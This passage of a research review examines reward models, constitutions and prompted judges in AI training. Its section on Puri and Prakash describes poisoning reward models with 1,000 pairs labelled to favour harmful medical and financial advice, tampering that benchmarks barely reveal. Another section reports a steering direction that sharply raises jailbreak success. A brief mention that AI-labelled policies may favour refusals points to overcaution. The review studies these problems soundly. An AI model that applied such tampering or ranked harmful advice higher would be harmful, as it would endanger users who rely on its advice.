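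The second dictionary covers five moral foundations, and its results are harder to interpret. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference ran in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing. A model that valued authority more should not also rank words for it higher as the worst thing. These three differences may show only that a model scores certain words highly whatever the question.

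The ten reward models come from several developers and differ in ways other than their base model. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same leaning in the language models themselves, before any reward training. The probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to agency and communion nouns followed the same pattern, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

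Christian and colleagues then computed the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. A plain log-ratio works badly for this because it is largest for junk tokens that neither model would produce. In an invented example, a token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other has a log-ratio of 9.2, while a real answer that rises from 2% to 20% has a log-ratio of only 2.3. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the junk token a score near zero and the real answer a score of 0.25. With this weighting, "Freedom" scored highest of the roughly 85,500 tokens in both vocabularies, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

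### The same data on different base models

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the same preference data and training settings for both. The data came from Skywork, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and from Unified Feedback, from which they drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. They scored the full vocabulary with these models after every 1,000 training steps.

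On the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start of training and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps. During those steps, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings then settled, but a gap remained. The source of the data had little effect on the gap, but more data reduced it, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it.

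That figure isn't a general threshold. When Christian and colleagues added a model based on Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma did, its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, the gap did not narrow. They also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But those researchers had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

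Two other papers also found that the base model has an influence. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed policies rather than reward models through training and found that the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects on how a policy trades off values than the feedback dataset or the alignment method did. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models rank it, even among models trained on the same source of data. This resembles the self-preference of prompted judges, and it is a concern when a developer builds the reward model and the policy from the same base.

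### What one-word answers can show

Scoring every possible answer shows which one the reward model ranks highest, whereas sampling answers from a policy can miss a high-scoring one and gives results that depend on the sampling method. One-word answers also make comparisons cleaner, because two reward models can score the same text and the candidates don't differ in length or layout.

But a reward model learns from full answers, so a single word is unlike nearly everything in its training data. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens, and that changing "greatest" to "worst" in the prompt does not simply reverse the ranking. A one-word ranking therefore partly reflects how common the words are and how the prompt is phrased. They also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, which is some evidence that the result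 extends to short phrases.

Neither paper shows that the leaning affects ordinary answers. Few users ask what the greatest thing ever is, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" doesn't show how a reward model would compare two paragraphs of advice to someone deciding whether to move away from an ailing parent. Christian and colleagues also didn't train a policy against these reward models, so we don't know how much of the leaning a policy would pick up.

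### A thousand harmful pairs

A 2026 experiment by Puri and Prakash suggests that labels can strongly influence a reward model, even though 13,000 pairs leave much of a base model's leaning in place. They looked for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Earlier researchers had found this in language models, for instance after training them to write insecure code.

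Puri and Prakash took two leading reward models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They trained each one further on 1,000 pairs about either medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both answers identify the likely cause, but the sound one says a doctor must see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. Paired answers were similar in length and hedging, so the reward models could not use those features to separate them.

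A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight areas of advice, including law, sport and home repairs. Before the extra training, both reward models scored the sound answer higher on every pair, but afterwards they scored the harmful one higher on about nine in ten. Puri and Prakash also trained the two underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs, either to imitate the harmful answers or with DPO on the full pairs. The table gives the share of test pairs on which each model favoured the harmful answer.

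| Base model and training topic | Language model before | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

(For the Llama reward model with financial training, Puri and Prakash also give 95.5%, but their results for the eight areas average 97.6%.)

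They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than the language models they are built from. The comparison isn't quite even, because a reward model gives each answer a score, whereas for a language model they had to use the answer's average probability per token. That number also reflects how ordinary the wording is, which may be why the untrained language models already favoured the harmful answer on about a quarter of pairs. Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities, as the implicit reward does, would have been a fairer test of DPO. Still, the reward models started from 0% and ended far higher, and the measure alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

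The preference for harmful answers spread less widely than the name "emergent misalignment" suggests. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama reward model favoured the harmful answer in 16.9% of cases after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. Most of those cases came from questions close to everyday advice, like a complaint about a husband. The reward models may have learned to favour plausible bad advice rather than harm in general.

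A standard benchmark would barely have revealed the change. The Llama reward model lost about five points on RewardBench 2, and both versions of it scored higher than the unaltered Qwen model. Anyone who downloads an open reward model could therefore miss such tampering. Puri and Prakash did not test whether a policy trained on the altered scores would become harmful.

They also examined how so few pairs could have this effect. The score depends on the angle between the activation h and the scalar head w, and is positive when the angle is below 90°. In the original Llama reward model, the angle averaged 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Medical training hardly changed the head, but it brought both averages to within about a degree of 90°, with the harmful answers on the positive side.

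As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. This also shrank the gap between sound and harmful answers, from 14.9° to 1.2°, but most pairs stayed in the right order, with the harmful answer ahead in 9.5% of them. Narrow training of either kind seems to shrink the gap, and the content of the labels then determines which kind of answer ranks higher. No one has tested whether the shrinking is necessary for the reversal.

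### Labels and base model together

One set of experiments used 100,000 preference pairs to shift a leaning, while the other used only 1,000 to reverse a preference. The models and measurements differ, but the most likely explanation is the pairs' content. Each of the 1,000 pairs compared a harmful answer with a sound one, and all the labels favoured the same kind of answer. General preference data seldom involves a choice between agency and communion, so most of its labels carry no information about that choice and leave the base model's leaning unchanged.

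The base model also affects how widely a reward model generalizes from its labels. The harmful pairs included no labelled legal or home-repair advice, but the training carried over to those areas, presumably because the base model already represented bad advice on different subjects in similar ways. A reward model's score therefore depends on both its labels and what its base model had learned, and no one can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

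Human labels don't fully ground a reward model in human judgement, because the base model can also shape its standards. Two developers can use the same labels, start from different language models and end up with reward models that apply different standards on matters the labels rarely covered. A developer can look for such matters by training reward models from two base models on the same labelled pairs, repeating each run to allow for chance, and checking where their rankings differ. Agreement is weaker evidence about the base models' influence, since the labels may have settled the matter or both base models may have learned the same leaning from similar text.

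## Does a language model hold values that a prompt can reach?

Training a model on its own verdicts seems to improve it without any new source of information. Lee and colleagues trained a model this way in the experiment where the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. If that model could tell which of its answers was worse, it isn't obvious why it would ever write the worse one, and if it couldn't, its verdicts should have been useless for training.

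Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, relates this puzzle to the data processing inequality, a theorem implying that processing data cannot add information about its source. A model that judges its own answers gets no outside labels, so it cannot learn new facts about harm from its verdicts. As a solution, Young proposes the latent value hypothesis, that a model has already picked up human values from its pretraining text but makes little use of them when it writes. Under this hypothesis, a prompt that asks for a judgement brings those values out, and training on the verdicts carries them over into the model's answers.

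People do supply one input, the constitution. It is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but it determines which of that text's many conflicting standards the judge applies.

### Three directions

Young turns the hypothesis into a linear model. Each answer has an activation h, as it does in a reward model, and three directions in the space of activations matter. The direction v tracks how safe an answer truly is, g tracks how likely the model is to write it, and j tracks how the prompted judge scores it:

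true safety = v · h + noise

log π₀(y|x) = g · h + a term that depends only on the request

P(A is better) = σ(j · h_A − j · h_B)

The last line is the Bradley–Terry model with j · h as the score. In this picture, a prompted judge is a reward model whose scalar head comes from the wording of a prompt rather than training on labels.

All three lines are assumptions. To support them, Young cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which found a single direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models. Deleting it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Young reports that the direction exists even before safety training, which suggests that it comes from pretraining. But the direction that controls refusal may not be the one that represents harm, since a model can refuse a harmless request.

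Under these assumptions, training to the balance point described earlier changes the generation direction from g to g + λj, where λ = 1/β.

Young works through an example in two dimensions, with v = (1, 0), g = (0.1, 0.995) and j = (0.95, 0.31). All three have a length of about 1, so the first coordinate measures how well a direction lines up with true safety. That alignment is 0.10 for generation and 0.95 for judging. With λ = 1, the new generation direction is:

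g + j = (1.05, 1.305), or about (0.63, 0.78) after rescaling to length 1

Training on the verdicts raised the policy's alignment with true safety from 0.10 to about 0.63. It stays below the judge's 0.95 because the sum still includes the old generation direction. With λ = 4, the alignment would reach about 0.87.

By the same arithmetic, a constitution could make the policy favour unsafe answers. If it brought out j = (−0.8, 0.6), the sum would be (−0.7, 1.595) and the policy's alignment would fall to about −0.40. Young expects such constitutions to exist because pretraining text includes forums that endorse manipulation and violence. They might not look harmful. One of Young's examples is a constitution that stresses "not being preachy", which was also Bai and colleagues' aim when they reworded their principles. Young has no experiment showing that such wording does harm, but the possibility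 is a reason to test how a constitution changes a policy's behaviour instead of relying on reading the text.

For a small λ, Young derives the effect of training on the average safety of the policy's answers:

change in average safety ≈ λ · Cov(j · h, v · h)

The covariance is over the answers the policy currently writes, and it is positive if the answers the judge scores higher tend to be safer. Young's abstract describes a stricter condition, that judging must track true values better than generation does, but the theorem doesn't require this. Even a judge whose scores have only a weak positive relation to safety improves the policy slightly.

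### Limits on what a prompt can bring out

The model's activations may not capture everything that makes an answer safe. Young measures this with ρ, the correlation between v · h and true safety. Suppose a judge has to pick the safer of two answers, and safety is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge's picks would be 0.56 safer on average than random picks. With the best possible prompt, the gain would be ρ times as large, or 0.45 if ρ were 0.8.

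Young expects larger models to have a higher ρ and cites the drop in quality that Lee and colleagues saw with smaller judges. The evidence is consistent with this, but it can't show that differences in values caused the drop. Much of it comes from summarisation, where a small model may judge badly because it misreads the source text.

A language model could also encode a value perfectly even if no prompt wording brings it out. Young treats this as a separate limit and doesn't explain how a prompt's text selects a direction, so developers can't use Young's model to predict which of two constitutions will work better.

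Qualities that are best in moderation don't fit the model at all. One sentence advising the user to check recent sources might improve the answer about South Africa's president, but five would make it worse. A direction for "more caution" helps a policy that is too blunt but harms one that is already too hesitant. Young calls this a genuine limitation and lists assertiveness, formality and level of detail as examples.

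### The assumed gap

The latent value hypothesis holds only if judging is better aligned with true values than generation is. Young derives this gap from two suppositions. One is that only a small fraction η of pretraining text concerns values, which dilutes the generation direction so that its alignment with v is only about η. The other is that a constitution makes the prompt directly about values, so the alignment of j with v is close to 1. The gap is then about 1 − η, or 0.99 if 1% of the text concerns values.

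The second supposition contains nearly the whole conclusion, because judging would obviously beat generation if a prompt pointed almost exactly at the true values. Whether a prompt can do so is the question the hypothesis was meant to answer. The first supposition is also doubtful, since nothing in the model makes the alignment of a direction equal to a share of the text.

Results from earlier sections suggest that the real alignment is lower. If the differences between answers' activations are normally distributed and spread evenly in every direction, a judge with an alignment of 0.95 would order about 90% of pairs correctly. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the large PaLM 2 agreed with human raters on only about 70% of harmlessness comparisons. Mistaken human labels may explain part of the shortfall, but 70% agreement doesn't support an alignment close to 1.

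Given the same prompt, the pretrained Llama and Gemma models that Christian and colleagues compared also differed in whether they favoured agency or communion. So that prompt cannot have pointed both models almost exactly at the same true values, at least on this choice.

### Measuring the gap between judging and generating

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the average quality of the answer that a model picks from N of its own and the average quality of a single answer. For short fiction, two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote several stories per prompt and compared every pair. GPT-5.2, the gold-standard judge, then compared the story that won most often with held-out stories. The chosen stories beat the single-story baseline from N = 2 onwards, and the advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter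 model.

For two answers, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap is a product:

gap = μ · ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's answers, and ν is the judge's skill. Skill is the probability of picking the better answer minus 0.5, with more weight on pairs that differ more.

In the earlier example, a judge with little skill still improves on the policy's answers. The policy gave the Zuma answer 60% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 40%. If the right answer, Ramaphosa, has a quality of 1 and the wrong one 0, two sampled answers differ 48% of the time, so μ is 0.48. Averaged over both orders, the judge preferred the Ramaphosa answer with probability only 0.55, so ν is 0.05. The gap is 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.024, so letting the judge pick between two answers raises the share of correct ones from 40% to 42.4%.

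They also prove that one small training step, with the judge's win rates as the reward, improves average quality by about λ/2 times the gap. This is Young's result in another form, since both results come from multiplying λ by the covariance between score and quality, which is half the gap when the scores are win rates.

This suggests a simpler explanation than Young's. A model writes worse answers because it samples from many possible ones, and its verdicts are useful as long as they beat chance on those samples. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to search, since a writer has to find a good story among countless others while a judge only has to recognise it. Neither explanation requires the model to hold values it ignores when it writes. A positive gap is therefore compatible with the latent value hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

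The gap can also disappear during training. If the policy's answers all become equally good or equally bad, μ falls to zero. If the judge can no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones, ν falls to zero. If the policy drifts towards answers that the judge overrates, ν becomes negative and further training makes the policy worse.

Motwani and colleagues used the gap to train the 4-billion-parameter model, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge compared stories on one rubric criterion at a time, and the researchers added a criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, so the improvement isn't just an artifact of GPT-5.2's judgements. In a separate run on health questions, the model's score on the HealthBench benchmark rose by 14.6%.

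The gain still depended on human judgement, because people wrote the rubric and the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions. The experiments also tested the quality of fiction and health advice, and a model that can recognise a better plot may not be as good at recognising a fairer answer to a moral question.

### A reward function inside next-token prediction

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function. They call it the endogenous reward and argue that developers can extract it without asking the model for a verdict.

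Their proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. They treat the people who wrote the training text as experts whose choice of words nearly maximises some unknown reward, with a little randomness. If so, the raw score that a language model gives each possible next token can serve as an estimate of the total reward still to come after choosing it. Subtracting the value of the next position from that estimate gives the reward for a single token. When these rewards are added up over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving:

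endogenous reward = log π(y|x) + a term that depends only on the request

The endogenous reward therefore ranks answers to a given request by their probability under the model. Unlike the implicit reward, it needs only one model. In Young's terms, j is the same as g. Training multiplies the generation direction by 1 + λ, so the policy gives its more probable answers even more often. That improves the policy only if the more probable answers tend to be better.

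This seems to hold in mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the endogenous reward from a frozen copy of itself, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They didn't test whether such training makes a model more honest or less harmful.

They also prove that a bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to the answer's length after reinforcement learning, but with the square of the length under plain imitation. A smaller bound on the worst-case error doesn't guarantee that the trained policy is better. The proof also depends on the expert assumption. Pretraining text includes abuse and falsehoods as well as careful writing, so the reward that explains it favours similar text rather than good behaviour.

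RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best of three methods for prompting the same Qwen model to act as a judge scored 64.6%. On safety, the trained reward model scored 95.7% and the endogenous reward 91.2%. The result doesn't show what pretraining alone provides, because developers had already trained this Qwen model to follow instructions.

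A prompt can still change what the endogenous reward favours. Li and colleagues tested this reward on data where the preferred answer depends on the field. With a prompt for academic work, it picked the preferred answer on 76.9% of academic examples and 52.6% of entertainment examples. With a prompt for entertainment, it did so on 30.4% of academic examples and 72.1% of entertainment examples. A prompt can therefore shift a model's standards, at least between familiar fields, even when nobody asks the model for a judgement.

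Repeating the process would change nothing, because the trained policy is already optimal for the reward that a developer would extract from it. Li and colleagues also warn that a model might reward itself for its own biases. Nothing in the method would correct a falsehood to which the model assigns high probability.

### One sentence or many rules

If pretraining has supplied the values, a constitution could be very short. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested this at Anthropic with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest dialogue models generalised from it, becoming harmless assistants that stated no interest in goals such as gaining power, even though the principle mentions neither harmlessness nor power. More detailed constitutions still gave better control over specific kinds of harm.

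This is some of the best evidence that a prompt can draw on much more than it spells out, but it also shows why that is risky. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the language model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. The result may favour the perspectives most common there, in ways that are hard to detect before deployment. A specific rule leaves less to fill in. In Young's model, both kinds of principle select a direction, but a developer has a better idea of where the specific one should point.

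Later researchers have reused the idea more than they have examined it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) both use the one-line principle as a baseline for robot behaviour, alongside a nine-line version adapted from Kundu and colleagues. The longer version isn't much more specific, so comparing the two mainly tests the effect of length. Four of its lines prohibit threatening, endangering or harming humanity, and none names a particular action to avoid.

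*C3AI* (2025) uses a statistical method to choose the most informative of Anthropic's 58 principles. The method kept 15 principles when applied to 300 conversations about harmlessness. They include broad principles, such as one labelled "Humanity First", and narrower ones about sensitivity to particular cultures and traditions. This fits Kundu and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds are useful.

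### Opposite framings of one issue

If a model firmly held a value, its position shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. A language model then rates how far the two answers agree. A score of 0 means the model contradicted itself completely on every issue, and 100 means it never contradicted itself. Refusing both prompts counts as fully consistent, and refusing only one scores 50.

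| Model | Consistency | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 235B, with thinking | 57.4 | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, without thinking | 42.9 | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, without thinking | 34.4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, pretrained only | 7.4 | 0.1% |

The rating model used a narrower range of scores than people did. It gave 8.1 to a set of answers written to contradict each other and 81.5 to a set written to agree, while people gave them 3 and 99. The pretrained GLM model was therefore about as inconsistent as the test can measure. Further training by its developer raised the score to 34.4, which suggests that much of whatever stability these models have comes after pretraining. Thinking raised the Qwen models' scores considerably but left Claude Sonnet 4's at 68.3 and slightly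 lowered GLM's. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

A model could have values and still score low, because the prompts tell it what to argue. A person could write essays for and against sweatshops for a debating class without being confused about the issue. A high score doesn't show that a model's values are good either, since a model that always defended sweatshops would score as well as one that always condemned them.

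The result for the pretrained model is also weaker evidence against Young's hypothesis than it seems. VAL-Bench tests what a model writes, and the hypothesis predicts that a pretrained model will write whatever the prompt invites. A relevant test would be to show the same model both essays, ask which is better under a given principle, and check whether its answer stays the same when the question is framed differently. Gupta and colleagues didn't try this, but they found slight signs that the model favours some values. Compared with the values that the prompts invited, its answers expressed accountability and equity more often and evasion of accountability less often. They also expressed "pragmatism over principle" more often, which is harder to call good.

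Some evidence suggests that judgements also shift with framing. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found that language models were far more sensitive than people to the framing of moral dilemmas. Developers could check for this by stating the same principle in opposite ways and comparing the verdicts, much as they might swap the order of two answers to check for order bias.

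### What a prompt adds

A prompt might bring out values that the model already has, or it might just make the model follow instructions. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference inside several open models, mainly small Qwen and Llama models. It uses ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power, security and tradition.

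The models answered real users' requests twice, once with no special instructions and once with a prompt telling them to hold a particular value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value. For each condition, Han and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the answers that didn't express the value from the average of those that did. This gave them an intrinsic direction and a prompted direction for every value. To test a direction, they added it to the model's activations while the model was answering and measured how the answers changed.

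The two directions overlapped for every value. The part they shared also reproduced the main structure of Schwartz's theory, in which compatible values such as benevolence and universalism lie close together and conflicting ones lie far apart. This supports the core of Young's hypothesis, because a prompt that names a value reaches something the model also uses without being prompted. However, these models had all been trained further after pretraining, so the shared part may not come from pretraining.

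The prompted directions also had an effect beyond what they shared with the intrinsic ones. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, adding the prompted direction raised the score for the target value by 2.21 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the intrinsic direction. After Han and colleagues removed the overlap from each, the prompted direction still raised the score by 1.62 points, but the intrinsic one raised it by only 0.47. When the models answered in their own words, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.52 points for the prompted direction and 0.48 for the intrinsic one on a ten-point scale. A fixed questionnaire may therefore exaggerate how much a prompt changes a model's values.

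Much of the extra component was the same for all ten values, which suggested it had little to do with any of them. Han and colleagues suspected that this common part reflected a general tendency to follow instructions, so they tested it on harmful requests, with system prompts that encouraged the model to comply. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding it raised the success rate of these attacks from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another.

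The models studied were answering requests, not judging pairs of answers. If judging works similarly, a constitution affects a verdict in two ways. It draws on the model's representation of a value, and it makes the model more inclined to follow the text, whatever its content. The second effect would help a developer whose constitution is sound, but it would also make a harmful or careless constitution more effective. A judge that applies a principle faithfully may therefore be obeying the text, so its agreement with the constitution can't show whether the model already held the value.

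The same experiments show that a model's stated values and its choices depend partly on the same internal directions. Directions that changed questionnaire answers also changed responses to dilemmas in which two values conflicted. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made of text-based games, adding the direction for power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while adding the one for benevolence reduced both. But researchers had deliberately steered these models, so the results don't show that an ordinary model's statements predict its choices. The assistants that Kundu and colleagues trained stated no interest in power, but only a test of their choices could show whether they would avoid seeking it.

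## Which trains the better model in direct comparisons?

Developers ultimately care about the policy that training produces, whatever values a judge or a set of labels contains. To find out whether a prompted judge or a reward model trains the better policy, researchers would ideally change only the scorer. In practice, the scorers they compare also differ in size, model family and whether they compare answers or rate them one at a time, so each trial compares particular scorers rather than prompted judges and reward models in general.

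### Human and AI labels for the same pairs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of human and AI labels. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, had the large version of PaLM 2 label them again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. All the reward models and policies started from the extra-small version of PaLM 2, so only the labels differed. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers to new requests.

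| Comparison (win rate of the first policy) | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Extra-small judge's labels against starting policy | 68% | not reported |
| Direct scoring against starting policy | 74% | 66% |
| Direct scoring against extra-small judge's labels | 60% | not reported |

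In direct comparisons, policies trained on AI labels and policies trained on human labels were statistically indistinguishable. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone, though Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after a correction for length.

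The tie on summaries is limited evidence that human and AI labels are equally good. A policy trained on labels from the extra-small PaLM 2 beat the starting policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on the large model's labels, even though the extra-small model had agreed with human raters far less often. If labels that much worse lowered the win rate by only three points, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in quality between human and AI labels. The reward models and policies may have been too small to benefit from better labels.

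The two kinds of label did produce different policies on harmlessness. Evaluators rated each answer separately and found 88% harmless from the AI-labelled policy, 76% from the human-labelled one and 64% from the starting policy. The AI-labelled policy scored highest even though the judge that labelled its data had often disagreed with the human labels for harm. Individual human labels for harm may be noisy, so a more consistent labeller may teach the standard better. Or the AI labels may have favoured refusals. The harmless rate can't separate these explanations, because evaluators will nearly always call a refusal harmless.

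Direct scoring beat the reward model trained on the extra-small judge's labels 60% of the time, with the same model as judge in both arms. The test was meant to show the effect of removing the reward model, but it also replaced pairwise comparisons with ratings from 1 to 10. Because the extra-small judge had a strong order bias, many of its averaged labels were probably close to 0.5, and a reward model learns little from such labels. Some of the advantage may therefore come from rating being easier than comparing for a weak judge. Lee and colleagues don't report a head-to-head test of direct scoring against human labels, and the two methods' win rates over the starting policy are too close to suggest a clear winner (74% and 73% on summaries).

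### Labels that fit together

The large PaLM 2 labelled each pair without reference to the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead had a pretrained model label a whole dataset jointly. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score on this formula:

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

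The sum is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the other examples, which tends to happen when all the labels follow one idea, such as mathematical correctness. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as preferring both A to B and B to A, or accepting two different answers to the same arithmetic problem. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

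There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the algorithm builds one step by step, starting with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if U rises, and if U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T drops as the search goes on. For example, it keeps a change that lowers U by 1 about 61% of the time when T is 2, but less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2. Accepting some bad changes early helps the algorithm recover from a poor first set of labels, and it can revisit an example to correct a mistake.

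Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 models on the labels. These models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the correct labels at judging school mathematics solutions and spotting common misconceptions. They were more accurate than models fine-tuned on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The same pretrained models, prompted for one label at a time, were often no more accurate than guessing, even with a carefully optimised prompt. A prompted judge can therefore do poorly because of how it was prompted, even when the model has the relevant knowledge.

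The comparison with crowdworkers is limited evidence against human judgement, because a human majority still defined the right answer. One person labelled each training pair, while the majority view of four people decided each test label. The algorithm's labels were therefore closer to a human consensus than one person's labels were.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method could not solve. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Accuracy was no better than chance. Coherent labels reflect a standard that the model would already apply, so they won't match a personal preference that nobody has told it about.

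Their largest test compared two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, each trained by reinforcement learning with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on 5,000 pairs that a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled under the description "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The other was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The assistants' average scores were about equal. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, and it learned faster.

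As in Lee and colleagues' trial, both arms used a reward model and differed in the source of the labels. The policy was far more capable than the extra-small PaLM 2, so the tie is stronger evidence about current practice. A weakness is that Claude 4 Opus's production reward model scored the assistants, and as another Anthropic reward model, it may share scoring tendencies with the two under test. Human evaluators might have ranked the assistants differently, especially on safety.

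### A judge that reasons against a reward model

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta compared reward models directly with language models that write out their reasoning before scoring. They trained one small policy, Qwen3 1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check, changing only the source of the reward. None of the scorers had a reference answer. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics contests and on a test of physics, which its training problems didn't cover.

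| Source of the reward | Type | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Athene 8B | Reward model | 29.8% | 13.2% |
| Skywork V2 8B, built on Llama 3.1 | Reward model | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath 7B | Reward model for mathematics | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted judge | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Prompted judge | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted judge | 41.3% | 16.4% |
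| Qwen3 32B | Prompted judge | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, trained to judge | Generative reward model | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The fairest comparison in the table is between Skywork V2 and the prompted Llama 3.1 8B, which are the same size and from the same model family. The policies trained with them ended 0.3 points apart on mathematics, and neither improved much on the starting policy. The better results came from Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, which reason at length before giving a score. Prompting itself therefore doesn't explain the judges' lead. Reasoning ability probably does. Size probably also helped the two large judges, but even the 1.7-billion-parameter judge beat all three reward models. Whitehouse and colleagues would have needed a conventional reward model built on Qwen3 32B to isolate the effect of the output format.

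On physics, the large prompted judges lost their advantage. Skywork V2 produced a slightly better policy than either of them, and the policy that judged its own answers was better still. These differences are small, but they are a reason not to treat the mathematics column as a general ranking.

Qwen3 32B was trained to judge answers sampled from the policy. GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer right or wrong, and Qwen3 32B was rewarded for giving the same mark. Its accuracy on such answers rose from 70.3% to 81.1%, but the policy trained with it scored only 1.5 points higher than one trained with prompted Qwen3 32B without this training. The policy trained with the trained judge was 6.6 points better on one contest and 3.5 points worse on another.

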